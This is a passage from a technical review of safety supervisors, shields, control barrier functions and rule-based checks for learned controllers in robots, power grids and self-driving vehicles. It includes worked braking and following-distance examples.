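where *v*i is the current speed, *v*f the final speed (zero for a full stop) and *a* the acceleration, which is negative when braking. At the speed limit of 25 km/h and a deceleration of 5 m/s², this gives 4.8 metres. The fallback brakes once the car is that close to its stopping point, just before the conflict point.

The supervisor was also active during training. Aksjonov and Kyrki trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The reward depended on speed, position in the lane, and forward and sideways acceleration, with a penalty of 25 points for every step in which the emergency brake was active. Training took 1.2 million steps in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, which is under seven hours of driving if each step was one tick of the 50 Hz simulation.

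The paper plots three runs of the trained network. In one, the oncoming car arrived late and the network's car went first. In the other two it gave way, once by slowing down and once by stopping very briefly. The emergency brake stayed off in all three. When the network's car went first, it drove well below the speed limit, probably because the network was trading speed for the other parts of the reward.

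Aksjonov and Kyrki then trained a second network without the 25-point penalty. In the plotted run, this network drove on until the emergency brake stopped the car. There was no collision, but the stop was uncomfortable and wasted energy. A supervisor that is active during training prevents the crashes from which the network would otherwise learn, so the designer has to penalize interventions instead. But the network then learns to avoid triggering the rule, even if the rule is wrong.

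The evidence is limited to four plotted runs and the training curves. Aksjonov and Kyrki give no collision statistics or intervention rate, and they do not prove that the switching rule is safe. The supervisor also had exact positions and speeds, which no real perception system provides. They call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the scene is simple and that the approach depends entirely on an accurate fallback and switching rule.

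The rule can also fail because the time to reach the conflict point is calculated on the assumption that the oncoming car keeps its speed. Suppose the turning car is going first and is four metres from the conflict point, moving at 7 metres a second, when the oncoming car speeds up. The turning car needs 4.9 metres to stop, so emergency braking would leave it on the conflict point, in the other car's path. Braking is therefore a safe fallback only where stopping is safe. Cruise's car was hit in a similar way after braking in the middle of a junction.

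### A pendulum and a rover

The fallback must also keep working when the rest of the software fails. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues, most of them at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, built an architecture to meet both requirements. A hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, runs the neural network in one machine and the supervisor and fallback in another. Only the protected machine can send commands to the motors. (Some of the team have ties to the company behind the hypervisor.)

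The first test was a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability. The supervisor switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back, and then returned control to the network. The supervisor also switches if the network's output is late, which matters here because the slowest complete pass through the network took 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period.

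The supervisor checked the current state instead of the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction, but they left it out because timing was tight and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recovery region. To test that margin, they simulated starting points on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered from all of them. This is reassuring for small model errors, but Jäger's robot shows that the real errors may be larger.

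The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor, where the team had no good model of the slippery floor. They used three zones instead of a recovery region, setting them by experiment based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. The supervisor limits the speed to 1.5 metres a second in the outer zone and 1 in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stops the rover until a person confirms it may continue. The supervisor stopped the rover in time when it drove at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor sent a stop command within 0.1 seconds.

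They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training, but the supervisor capped the rover's speed near the walls and it finished the course. The protection was weaker at the sides, where the team had made the zones smaller than full safety would require. Larger zones would have caused too many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

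Isolation doesn't protect against every shared fault. The rover's network and supervisor relied on the same lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, so both would miss any obstacle it failed to detect. This would be a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables both the learned component and the part meant to check it. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for sensor faults but did not build one. A physical fault can also invalidate the recovery region, because the fallback's design may no longer suit the damaged machine, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex*.

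### Checking a backup plan at every step

A recovery region computed in advance has to cover every situation the machine may meet, and for complicated machines it may be hard to compute or very small. Backup-plan checking, also called model predictive shielding, avoids this by checking each proposed action while the machine runs. The supervisor predicts the action's result and simulates the backup plan from there. It allows the action only if the plan reaches a known safe condition, such as a standstill, within *N* steps without breaking the specification.

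For example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 50 metres from the obstacle, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s². If the learned component proposes to hold the speed, the car will be 30 metres away after one second and will need 40 metres to stop, so the supervisor rejects the action. If it proposes to brake at 3 m/s², the car will be 31.5 metres away after one second, travelling at 17 metres a second, and will need 28.9 metres to stop, so the supervisor accepts the action. A full stop from there takes 3.4 seconds, so *N* must be at least four one-second steps, or the supervisor would reject this safe action.

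If the supervisor later rejects an action, the car can carry out the backup plan checked one step earlier, so it always has a way to stop as long as it starts with one and the predictions are right. This is the same induction as for the safe set, but with a stored plan instead of a precomputed region.

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) traces the method's development in stages. The first version balanced a pole on a simulated cart without randomness. A robust version handles random disturbances by simulating many possible outcomes, which gives a probability of recovery but no guarantee. A dynamic version looks for the backup plan that also earns the most reward, so that an intervention loses less progress.

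If the machine's dynamics are unknown, the supervisor can learn them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model that gives an error range with each prediction. The supervisor accepts an action only if the whole range of predicted paths returns to a region already shown to be safe. *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup policy alongside the main one. This departs from the original Simplex idea, because the backup is no longer a simple controller that people have verified. In one mode, RECREG computes the probability of staying safe exactly, but in another it has to estimate that probability from experience.

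Simulating possible futures takes time, and the guarantee fails if the check is late. Jäger and colleagues compromise by computing recovery regions in advance for different path curvatures, which took about 100 minutes per fallback. While driving, the robot combines the regions that match the path ahead. Over almost 82,000 decisions, this took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst.

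### Supervising the whole mission

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) defines a mission by the checkpoints the vehicle must visit, its goal, the areas it must not enter and its remaining fuel. The framework's supervisor simulates each high-level command several steps ahead and accepts it only if the vehicle stays safe and can still complete the mission.

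They tested this with 108 runs per method in a highway simulator, using a planner that sometimes gave faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. Without a supervisor, the vehicle completed 44% of its missions. A Simplex supervisor that considered only driving safety also reached 44% and detected none of the mission faults. With the mission-level supervisor, the vehicle completed 73%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Most of these tests used a rule-based planner, but in a smaller trial with a trained neural network (36 runs per method), the supervisor raised completion from 28% to 75%.

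Early detection mattered here too. A monitor that checked the mission only in the current state flagged problems at a rate of 41%, but the vehicle completed only 44% of its missions because the warnings often came too late. With a predictive supervisor looking one step ahead, the vehicle completed 52% of its missions, with about 17 interventions per run. Looking four steps ahead raised completion to 72% and reduced interventions to five per run. The four-step version also rejected 8% of acceptable commands when there were no faults. This rate was 11% at six steps and 2% at eight, an erratic pattern that suggests there were too few runs to show how looking further ahead affects it.

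Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which the mission failed despite the supervisor. Detection was late or absent in nine, but the fallback had taken over at some point in all 30. Basic driving safety failed in 24 of the runs. The fallback only follows the lane and slows down. This was often not enough in dense traffic, and it can't return a vehicle to a missed checkpoint. Tsai and Hariri suggest a stronger fallback that can also plan a new route.

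## How do rules confine a learned controller to a set of safe actions?

A Simplex supervisor takes all control away from the learned component, and the mission then depends on a fallback that can often do little more than brake. A shield instead leaves the learned component in charge and removes only the actions outside the safe action set. The designer therefore has to work out which actions are safe in each state the machine may reach. If the number of states is limited, a computer can do this in advance.

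### Computing a shield as a game

The safe actions can be computed by treating control as a game between the controller and its environment. In each turn, the controller picks an action, and then the environment picks any outcome that the disturbance set allows. The controller loses if the system ever breaks its specification. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) defines a shield as a winning strategy in this game. If the controller can still win from the current state and takes only actions that the shield allows, the system will never break its specification, whichever of the allowed outcomes occur. Real environments are rarely hostile, but treating the environment as an opponent ensures that the shield covers every disturbance in the set.

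Corsi and colleagues use a standard algorithm to solve the game, which amounts to this:

1. Start with all the states that meet the specification at this moment.
2. For each state in the set, check whether some action keeps the system in the set for every possible outcome.
3. Discard the states that have no such action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass discards nothing.

In symbols, each pass replaces the current set *S*ᵢ with

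*S*ᵢ₊₁ = { *x* in *S*ᵢ : some *u* in *U* has *R*(*x*, *u*) inside *S*ᵢ }.

If the number of states is finite, the procedure must end, because every pass except the last removes at least one state. The final set is the largest safe set, and the shield allows the robust actions in each state of that set.

Suppose a cart is *d* cells from a wall and has a speed of 0, 1 or 2. In each turn it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. At *d* = 0 it is right in front of the wall and will crash if it moves one more cell.

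The first pass discards one state, *d* = 0 with speed 2. The cart can slow down to 1 at best, and then it moves one cell into the wall. The second pass looks for states from which every action leads to a crash or to that lost state. There are none, so the algorithm stops. The shield allows these new speeds:

| Distance to the wall | Current speed 0 | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
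| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

At *d* = 2 and speed 1, accelerating causes no immediate crash. But the cart moves two cells and ends up just in front of the wall at speed 2, which is the lost state. The shield therefore blocks acceleration here.

With a top speed of 3, the second pass also finds a state to discard. At *d* = 2 and speed 3, the cart can slow only to 2, which takes it to *d* = 0 at speed 2. The algorithm can discard the earlier state only after the first pass has discarded the later one. In general, each pass traces unavoidable failure one step further back.

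Suppose the environment can now make a move too: the floor is slippery and may carry a moving cart one cell further than intended. With a top speed of 2 again, *d* = 1 at speed 2 is now also lost, because even if the cart slows to 1, it may travel two cells. The shield allows a speed of 2 only at least five cells away, instead of three, and a speed of 1 only at least two cells away, instead of one. These limits don't depend on how often the floor is slippery.

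### The most permissive shield

The shield in the table is the most permissive, because it allows every action that any safe controller could take. Brorholt and colleagues obtain it as the union of all shields for the same specification. At *d* = 2 and speed 1, one safe shield might allow only braking and another only holding the speed. Allowing both is also safe, because either action leads to a state from which the controller can still stay safe.

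This doesn't work for every kind of specification. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, with liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. Suppose the cart also has to reach the wall at some point. It can wait any finite number of turns and still comply, but a shield that allowed all of these delays would also allow the cart to wait forever without ever reaching the wall. This is one reason most shields deal only with safety.

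Anand and colleagues enforce liveness with a setting that an operator can change while the machine runs. The setting determines how strongly the shield shifts the learned policy's probabilities towards actions that make progress. For example, the shield could push a robot strongly towards its charging station when its battery is nearly empty, and otherwise let it follow its learned policy closely.

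### When the states are continuous or the dynamics unknown

A real robot's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list its states. Corsi and colleagues divide the state space into grid cells and treat each cell as one state. For every cell and action, they count as possible outcomes all the cells the robot could reach from anywhere in the starting cell, under any disturbance. Because this overestimates what can go wrong, the resulting shield is safe for the real robot as long as the model is right. But the shield may forbid safe actions, and the method may fail to find a shield where one exists. Finer cells reduce these problems but take longer to compute.

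The computation required grows very fast with the number of state variables. If each variable's range is divided into 100 parts, two variables give ten thousand cells and six give a trillion. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) report in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability analysis, a well-known method for computing safe sets, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables unless the system has a special structure.

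If no model of the machine is available, the designer can learn one from data, as Reed and Lahijanian did for the satellite shield. Their statistical model predicts the next state with an error range, from which they calculate lower and upper limits on the probability that each action moves the machine from one region to another. The algorithm then assumes the worst probabilities within those limits and removes every action that could push the risk of a violation above a chosen threshold. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on assumptions about how smooth the unknown dynamics are.

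### Replacing, masking and projecting

The most permissive shield determines which actions are allowed, but not what should happen when the learned component selects a disallowed one. Krasowski and colleagues sorted 47 studies into three groups by how they handle this case.

**Replacement** checks the proposed action *u* and substitutes another one if it is unsafe:

executed action = *u* if *u* is in *U*safe(*x*), and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise.

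The substitute *ψ*(*x*) can come from a fallback controller or be drawn at random from the safe actions. In an early shield by Alshiekh and colleagues, the learned component provided a ranked list of actions, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one.

**Masking** removes the unsafe actions before the learned component chooses. If the policy gives action *u* a probability of π(*u* | *x*), the masked policy gives each safe action a probability of

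π(*u* | *x*) / Σ π(*v* | *x*), summed over all *v* in *U*safe(*x*),

and each unsafe action a probability of zero. Suppose the cart is at *d* = 2 with speed 1, and its policy gives accelerating 50%, holding the speed 30% and braking 20%. After masking, holding has a probability of 60% and braking 40%.

**Projection** carries out the safe action closest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖*v* − *u*‖² over all *v* in *U*safe(*x*).

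In the braking example, how hard the car brakes can differ greatly depending on how an unsafe action is replaced. The car's brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², and it has to brake at 2.4 m/s² or more. If the learned component proposes to hold the speed, projection makes the car brake at 2.4 m/s², a full-braking fallback makes it brake at 5 m/s², and a random draw from the range between them averages 3.7 m/s².

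The methods also need different information. Replacement requires only checking one action and knowing one safe alternative, so it may be the only option when time is short. Masking requires knowing much of the safe action set before the controller chooses, and projection requires a meaningful distance between actions. Braking rates have such a distance, but it is hard to say whether opening one valve is closer to opening another or to doing nothing.

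Masking best suits a controller that chooses from a short list of actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that translates a small grid world into a formal model, computes a shield and passes it to the learning algorithm as a list of allowed and forbidden actions at each step. In one test world, the agent must cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. In another, it must avoid an adversary. Because the shield already prevents the adversary from catching it, the agent can use its training to learn how to reach the goal.

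### Control barrier functions

For machines whose state changes smoothly, engineers often write the constraint for projection with a control barrier function. This is a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or positive throughout the safe set, as *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) defines it, and negative outside. Let the state change at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*,

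where *f* now describes how the state drifts without control and *g* how the action affects it. The control barrier function condition is

∇*h*(*x*) · ( *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* ) ≥ −*α*( *h*(*x*) ).

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. On the right, *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The condition lets *h* fall quickly well inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge, so the state cannot leave the set.

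The filter then solves an optimisation problem at every moment:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*L‖² subject to the condition above,

where *u*L is the learned component's action. The condition is linear in *u*, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the solution as an explicit formula.

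For the braking car, a natural choice is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If *a* is the acceleration and *α*(*h*) = *ch* for some constant *c*, the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *b* ( *ch*/*v* − 1 ).

At 20 metres a second and 50 metres from the obstacle, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², *h* is 10 metres. With *c* = 1 per second, the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, close to the earlier result for a car that decides once a second. With *c* = 2 it can hold its speed for now, and with *c* = 0.5 it has to brake at 3.75 m/s² or more. In theory, all three settings are safe, and all require full braking once *h* reaches zero. A larger *c* lets the car brake later but leaves a smaller safety margin if the model is wrong.

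The hardest part is usually finding *h*, especially when obstacles move. The optimisation problem may also have no solution. For example, if the designer assumes the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² but they only manage 4, the condition at the edge of the safe set requires more braking than the car can produce. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies where such conflicts between safety and actuator limits arise in systems with linear dynamics.

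A filter can also keep a machine safe but stop it from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal directly behind a round obstacle. The learned component commands forward motion, the filter removes it, and no sideways motion is left to take the robot around the obstacle, so it stops. The simulations in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) produced such unwanted stopping points next to both concave and convex obstacles. Some of these points are stable, so a small push won't free the robot. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), this can happen even if the original controller would have reached the target from any starting point.

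Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) point out in *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* that an active safety filter changes the dynamics for which engineers designed the original controller. The filter can reduce the system's tolerance for delays or model errors, or even destabilise it, while the safety constraint still holds. Engineers who have thoroughly tested a controller without its filter therefore have to test it again with the filter on.

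### What enforcement does to learning

A shield that operates during training, as Aksjonov and Kyrki's supervisor did, changes the data the learned component trains on. Krasowski and colleagues tested this effect in two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a small drone in place. They used five reinforcement learning algorithms with ten random seeds each.

The shielded versions never violated the specification, while the unshielded ones still did even after their performance had levelled off. Random replacement earned the highest average reward, ahead of projection and masking, and intervened least. The masking result needs some caution because no method existed for masking continuous actions, so Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple one. It squeezes the full range of actions into a box inside the safe action set, and that box can leave out many safe actions.

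Designers must also decide what feedback the learning algorithm receives after an override. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic, which estimates how good an action is, on the action that was executed. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, this improved the results for projection but worsened them for replacement. Both methods worked best when the algorithm learned from the proposed action, with a penalty subtracted from the reward whenever the shield intervened. With this penalty, the shielded versions outperformed the average of the unshielded ones.

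*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains that projection without a penalty causes a problem called action aliasing, in which different proposals become the same action. If the car has to brake at 2.4 m/s² or more, proposals to accelerate at 1.6 m/s², hold its speed or brake at 1 m/s² all become braking at 2.4 m/s². They earn the same reward, so the network can't learn from it that the last proposal was nearly right.

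The effect depends on where the projection sits in the training process. If engineers treat it as part of the environment, the network learns only from the results. If they make it the last layer of the policy, the training signal runs back through the projection. By the chain rule, that signal contains the factor

d(executed action) / d(proposed action),

which is zero for all three of the car's proposals, because a small change in any of them leaves the executed action at 2.4. The network then learns nothing from these cases. With several control inputs, the signal disappears only in the direction in which the projection moves the action. When the projection is part of the environment, the critic's estimate should in theory be just as flat. In practice the critic is imperfect, and its errors can leave enough of a slope to learn from.

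Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable reward is the same whether the projection is in the environment or inside the policy. For A2C, an algorithm with a randomised policy, the individual training updates are also identical. Differences appeared with TD3, whose policy always gives the same action in the same state. Without a penalty or an extra loss term, keeping the projection in the environment was clearly better in three of four tasks, and some of the training runs with the projection inside the policy never converged. With one of these additions, projecting inside the policy matched or beat projecting in the environment on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation. These results use the best of four penalty weights for each task, which an engineer would have to find first.

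Penalties do not help in every task. In a navigation task where the shortest safe path runs close to obstacles, every remedy slightly lowered A2C's performance. A network penalized for reaching the edge of the safe action set will tend to avoid that edge, even when the best action is there. In the two balancing tasks, the best actions lie well inside the safe set, so avoiding the edge does little harm to performance.

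Replacement or projection in the environment, with a moderate penalty, seems a sensible starting point for most projects, although the evidence comes from small simulated tasks. Engineers will probably need to keep the shield after training. In one of Markgraf and colleagues' illustrations, the policy settled on an unsafe action because the projection had always corrected it.

### Several machines at once

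The computation needed for a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so shields are hard to compute for groups of machines. Brorholt and colleagues studied a platoon of cars in which each car must keep between 0 and 200 metres from the one ahead. Once a second, each car picks an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². They tried to compute one joint shield for only three cars, and stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done.

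The alternative is a separate shield for each car, based only on its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. This fails at first because no shield can guarantee its car's safety alone. A car can't prevent the one behind from running into it, and after such a crash it might stop where it can no longer keep its distance from the car ahead.

Brorholt and colleagues solved this with assume-guarantee reasoning. The rear car's shield guarantees that the car won't hit the one ahead, without assuming anything about other shields. The next car's shield assumes that guarantee and provides the same one to the car in front of it, and so on up the platoon. The fixed order matters because two cars that each relied on the other's guarantee could both be wrong. The cars don't need to communicate while driving.

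To compare the two methods, the team cut the maximum distance to 50 metres. The joint shield for three cars took 78 minutes to compute, and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At the full maximum of 200 metres, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the team reused it for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

The shields also made learning easier. With rear-end collisions ruled out, each car depends only on the traffic ahead, so the team could train the cars one after another. The trained cars kept an average gap of about 29 metres, compared with 80 for shielded cars that acted at random. The best policy from a leading algorithm without shields reduced the gap to about 19 metres but risked a crash. Other runs of that algorithm did much worse.

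The same approach worked for a simulated chemical plant with ten connected storage tanks, where computing the shields took less than a second. A tank can't be guaranteed to meet its customers' demand unless the tanks that feed it never run empty, so the team made that a guarantee too. They had to find these guarantees by hand, which they call "an art". The safety proof also covers only the group as a whole, so if one car's shield fails, or a human driver without a shield joins the platoon, the guarantees that depend on that car no longer hold.

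### When the specification changes on the way

A shield computed in advance fits one specification, but a robot in an unknown building discovers new obstacles as it moves. Corsi and colleagues divide the square area their robot sees into 400 cells. Any cell may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, too many to prepare a shield for each. They therefore compute one shield per cell in advance and combine the relevant ones during operation, by intersecting their allowed actions and removing dead ends.

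Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 with the finest. On 70 random navigation problems for each grid, combining the prepared shields was almost always faster than computing a new one from scratch at every step, by up to five times with the finest grid. It still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on a personal computer. The simulated robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so a real one would have to move more slowly or use a coarser grid.

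Another difficulty is that an action may be safe given what the robot can see, yet lead it to a place where a newly visible obstacle leaves no safe action. To prevent this, the shield treats everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle. If the robot arrives somewhere for which no new shield exists, it keeps using the old one, which can still keep it inside the area it had already seen. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a safe action, provided the obstacles don't move. But the robot sometimes got stuck, a known problem with shields.

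### Shortening the list of actions for a power grid

In a power grid, the learned component may have to choose from thousands of switching actions. When a line carries too much current, operators can often relieve it by changing how lines connect inside a substation, so that current takes other routes. With two busbars (the conductors that join lines together) and eight connections, a substation has 2⁷ = 128 different arrangements. A grid with twenty such substations has 2,540 ways to change a single substation and about 10⁴² arrangements overall.

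Projection helps little here, because two similar arrangements can have very different effects on the current. Masking works better, because a rule can simulate each candidate action and remove those that would overload a line. Grid operators also commonly apply the N−1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working if any one component fails. An action that meets this criterion is a robust action, where the disturbance set is the loss of each single component.

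Checking every action takes time, because testing all 2,540 actions against the loss of each line in a 100-line grid requires 254,000 simulations per decision. Engineers can therefore search in advance for a few hundred actions that often relieve overloads, and let the learned agent choose only from those. The agent also learns more easily because it has fewer options to explore. The shortlist doesn't guarantee safety, because an action that usually helps can overload a line in current conditions. Each action therefore still needs a check before use. The shortlist may also leave out the only action that would work in a rare emergency.

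Published experiments on shielded learning in energy systems mostly concern other decisions, such as when to buy or use electricity. Krasowski and colleagues' survey lists six studies of power systems, all in simulation. Four used projection, one used replacement and one used masking. In the replacement study, by Ceusters and colleagues, shielded agents performed better at the start of training than an unshielded one, and taking substitute actions from a fallback controller worked better than drawing them at random.

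In another task of this kind, one of four tested by Markgraf and colleagues, the agent had to keep a building near a set temperature while spending as little as possible on electricity. These aims conflict, and the cheapest action may lie at the edge of what the temperature limits allow. With A2C, penalties for touching that edge improved the result only slightly, whereas such penalties helped a great deal in the balancing tasks.

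## How do self-driving systems choose between learned and rule-based plans?

Shields usually check one action at a time. Self-driving software plans several seconds ahead, so its rules can check whole trajectories, which specify a path and the speed along it. One or more planners propose trajectories, and a selector then picks one. The planners and the selector may each be learned or rule-based.

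### Proposing and ranking

Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes such a design at Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. The software repeats three steps many times a second:

1. It proposes a broad set of trajectories, leaving out those that the truck could not physically drive.
2. It ranks them, using a score learned from expert drivers together with hand-written invariants, such as never leaving the roadway.
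3. The truck starts to follow the highest-ranked trajectory, until new sensor data restarts the process.

The training adjusts the score *R* to make the expert drivers' choices as probable as possible. In the standard form of this method, the probability of a trajectory *τ* is

P(*τ*) = e^*R*(*τ*) / Σ e^*R*(*σ*), summed over all proposals *σ*.

Three proposals with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first would take the truck off the roadway, the software has to choose the second, even though the learned part scores it much lower.

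The rules matter most in rare situations, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Few expert demonstrations of these exist, and Bagnell notes that even experts may react badly to something they have never met. Learning is better suited to judging other drivers' intentions. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) gives the example of a truck that is trying to change lanes into a small gap. If the driver behind the gap slows down slightly, no simple rule can determine whether that is an invitation. Stopping at a red light needs no such judgement, so Aurora encodes it directly.

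A selector can only choose among the plans it receives. If they all fail the check, the car needs a fallback or some way to pick the least bad plan.

### What the companies have published

NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, combines two complete planners. One is a conventional "classical stack", and the other uses Alpamayo, a learned model that reasons about the scene in steps before proposing a trajectory. An arbitration layer evaluates both trajectories in real time and selects one, according to an NVIDIA manager's presentation at an industry summit (日経ビジネス電子版, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026). The newest Alpamayo has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car.

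NVIDIA has said much less about how the layer chooses. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo without describing them. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang lists a "policy and safety evaluator", which may be the same component. NVIDIA's longer *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, which seems to predate Alpamayo, describes a planning module that scores trajectories, but it doesn't describe a choice between two stacks. It is therefore unclear whether people wrote the selection criteria or a network learned them, and what happens if both trajectories are bad.

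Waymo calls its validation layer independent and a "hard backstop", but the layer's independence depends on its inputs. In the large model from which Waymo derives its onboard software, a single decoder produces both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them, and Waymo designed the onboard software to mirror that structure. If the shared part of the model misses a cyclist, the trajectory and the signal meant to check it could both be wrong, a common-cause failure. Waymo may have other safeguards against this, but its description of the layer includes neither these nor an intervention rate.

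General Motors describes a similar arrangement in *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), where guardrails check trajectories against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal argues that adding guardrails to an end-to-end network isn't enough, because the network remains hard to inspect and validate. GM therefore also trains its network to output a map and the tracks of other road users, which both the planner and the guardrails can use. Bagnell gives the same reason for having such outputs at Aurora, saying that a rule against leaving the roadway requires software that represents a roadway. But because the planner and the guardrails share these outputs, a perception error can cause errors in both.

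Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published the most about its rules. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving, as a set of principles that a network doesn't need to learn. In a later post, Mobileye (2026) says RSS helps keep the vehicle's decisions within "verifiable safety boundaries", but gives no figures. Mobileye (2026) also reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for highly automated driving in March 2026. That recommendation concerns how Mobileye manages safety and doesn't measure what RSS contributes on the road.

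There is fairly good documentation that these companies put checks around learned planners, but much less on how the checks work or how often they intervene. 日経ビジネス電子版 reports that a PwC consultant at the September summit called combinations of rule-based safety constraints and end-to-end AI the mainstream of development.

### Developers that rely on one network

In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, gives a commercial reason for relying mainly on one end-to-end network. Wayve sells to many carmakers, and building a separate network for each application would overload the company. A general network spreads the cost and adapts quickly to each customer's needs.

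Turing, a Japanese start-up, also uses a single network, which turns images from seven cameras into a planned path and vehicle control. At the summit it showed drives in Tokyo without human intervention, and others on snowy roads in Nagano. The network had received no extra training for the conditions in some of these drives. The company selected the demonstrations, but they illustrate the flexibility that developers hope to get from one network. To deal with pedestrians who step out of blind alleys, Turing is designing the model to account for what might be hidden from the cameras, while RSS has a written rule for the same problem.

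Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz report in *Autonomous decisions* that Tesla has described its system as running from "photons to driving control decisions" without hand-written "glue code". Urmson doubts that any such system can stay free of hand-written code, because human drivers often roll through stop signs, a network that imitates them will do so too, and engineers will have to patch its output. He expects these patches to become unmaintainable without a framework for them. Urmson runs a competing company, and better training data could remove some of these habits, but the example shows that learning from people and obeying the law are different aims.

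### A following distance that anyone can check

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced RSS at Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observed that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. For example, a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

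The model formalises five common-sense rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is limited. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so.

For the first rule, the worst case is that the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still speeding up. The minimum safe gap is

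*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*own) − *v*f² / (2*b*lead),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time and *a* its greatest acceleration during that time. After responding, the rear car brakes at *b*own or more, while the front car brakes at *b*lead or less.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car may brake at up to 8 m/s².

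| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before it responds | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | 25.0 m |
| **Minimum safe gap** | | **40.4 m** |

The gap is about two seconds of driving. When it falls below the minimum, the situation is dangerous under RSS, and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, then must brake at *b*own or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off again while the situation is dangerous.

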